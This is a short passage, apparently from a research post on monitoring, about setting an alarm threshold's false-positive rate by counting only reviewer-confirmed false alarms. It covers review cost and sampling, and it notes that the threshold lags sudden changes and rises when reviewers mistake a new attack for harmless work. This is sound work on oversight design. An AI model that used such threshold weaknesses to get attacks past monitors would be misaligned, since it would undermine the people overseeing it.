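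Controlling the FPR is easier because a benign case counts as a false positive only if it raises an alarm, so reviewing the alarms provides all the labels needed. An operator could apply Atarmla's rule but count only alarms that reviewers have confirmed as false, so that real attacks no longer push the threshold up. Reviewing 10 alarms a day takes less than an hour, and at 10,000 a day the operator could estimate the total number of false alarms from a random sample. The threshold would still lag behind sudden changes in benign behaviour and rise if reviewers mistook a new kind of attack for harmless work.
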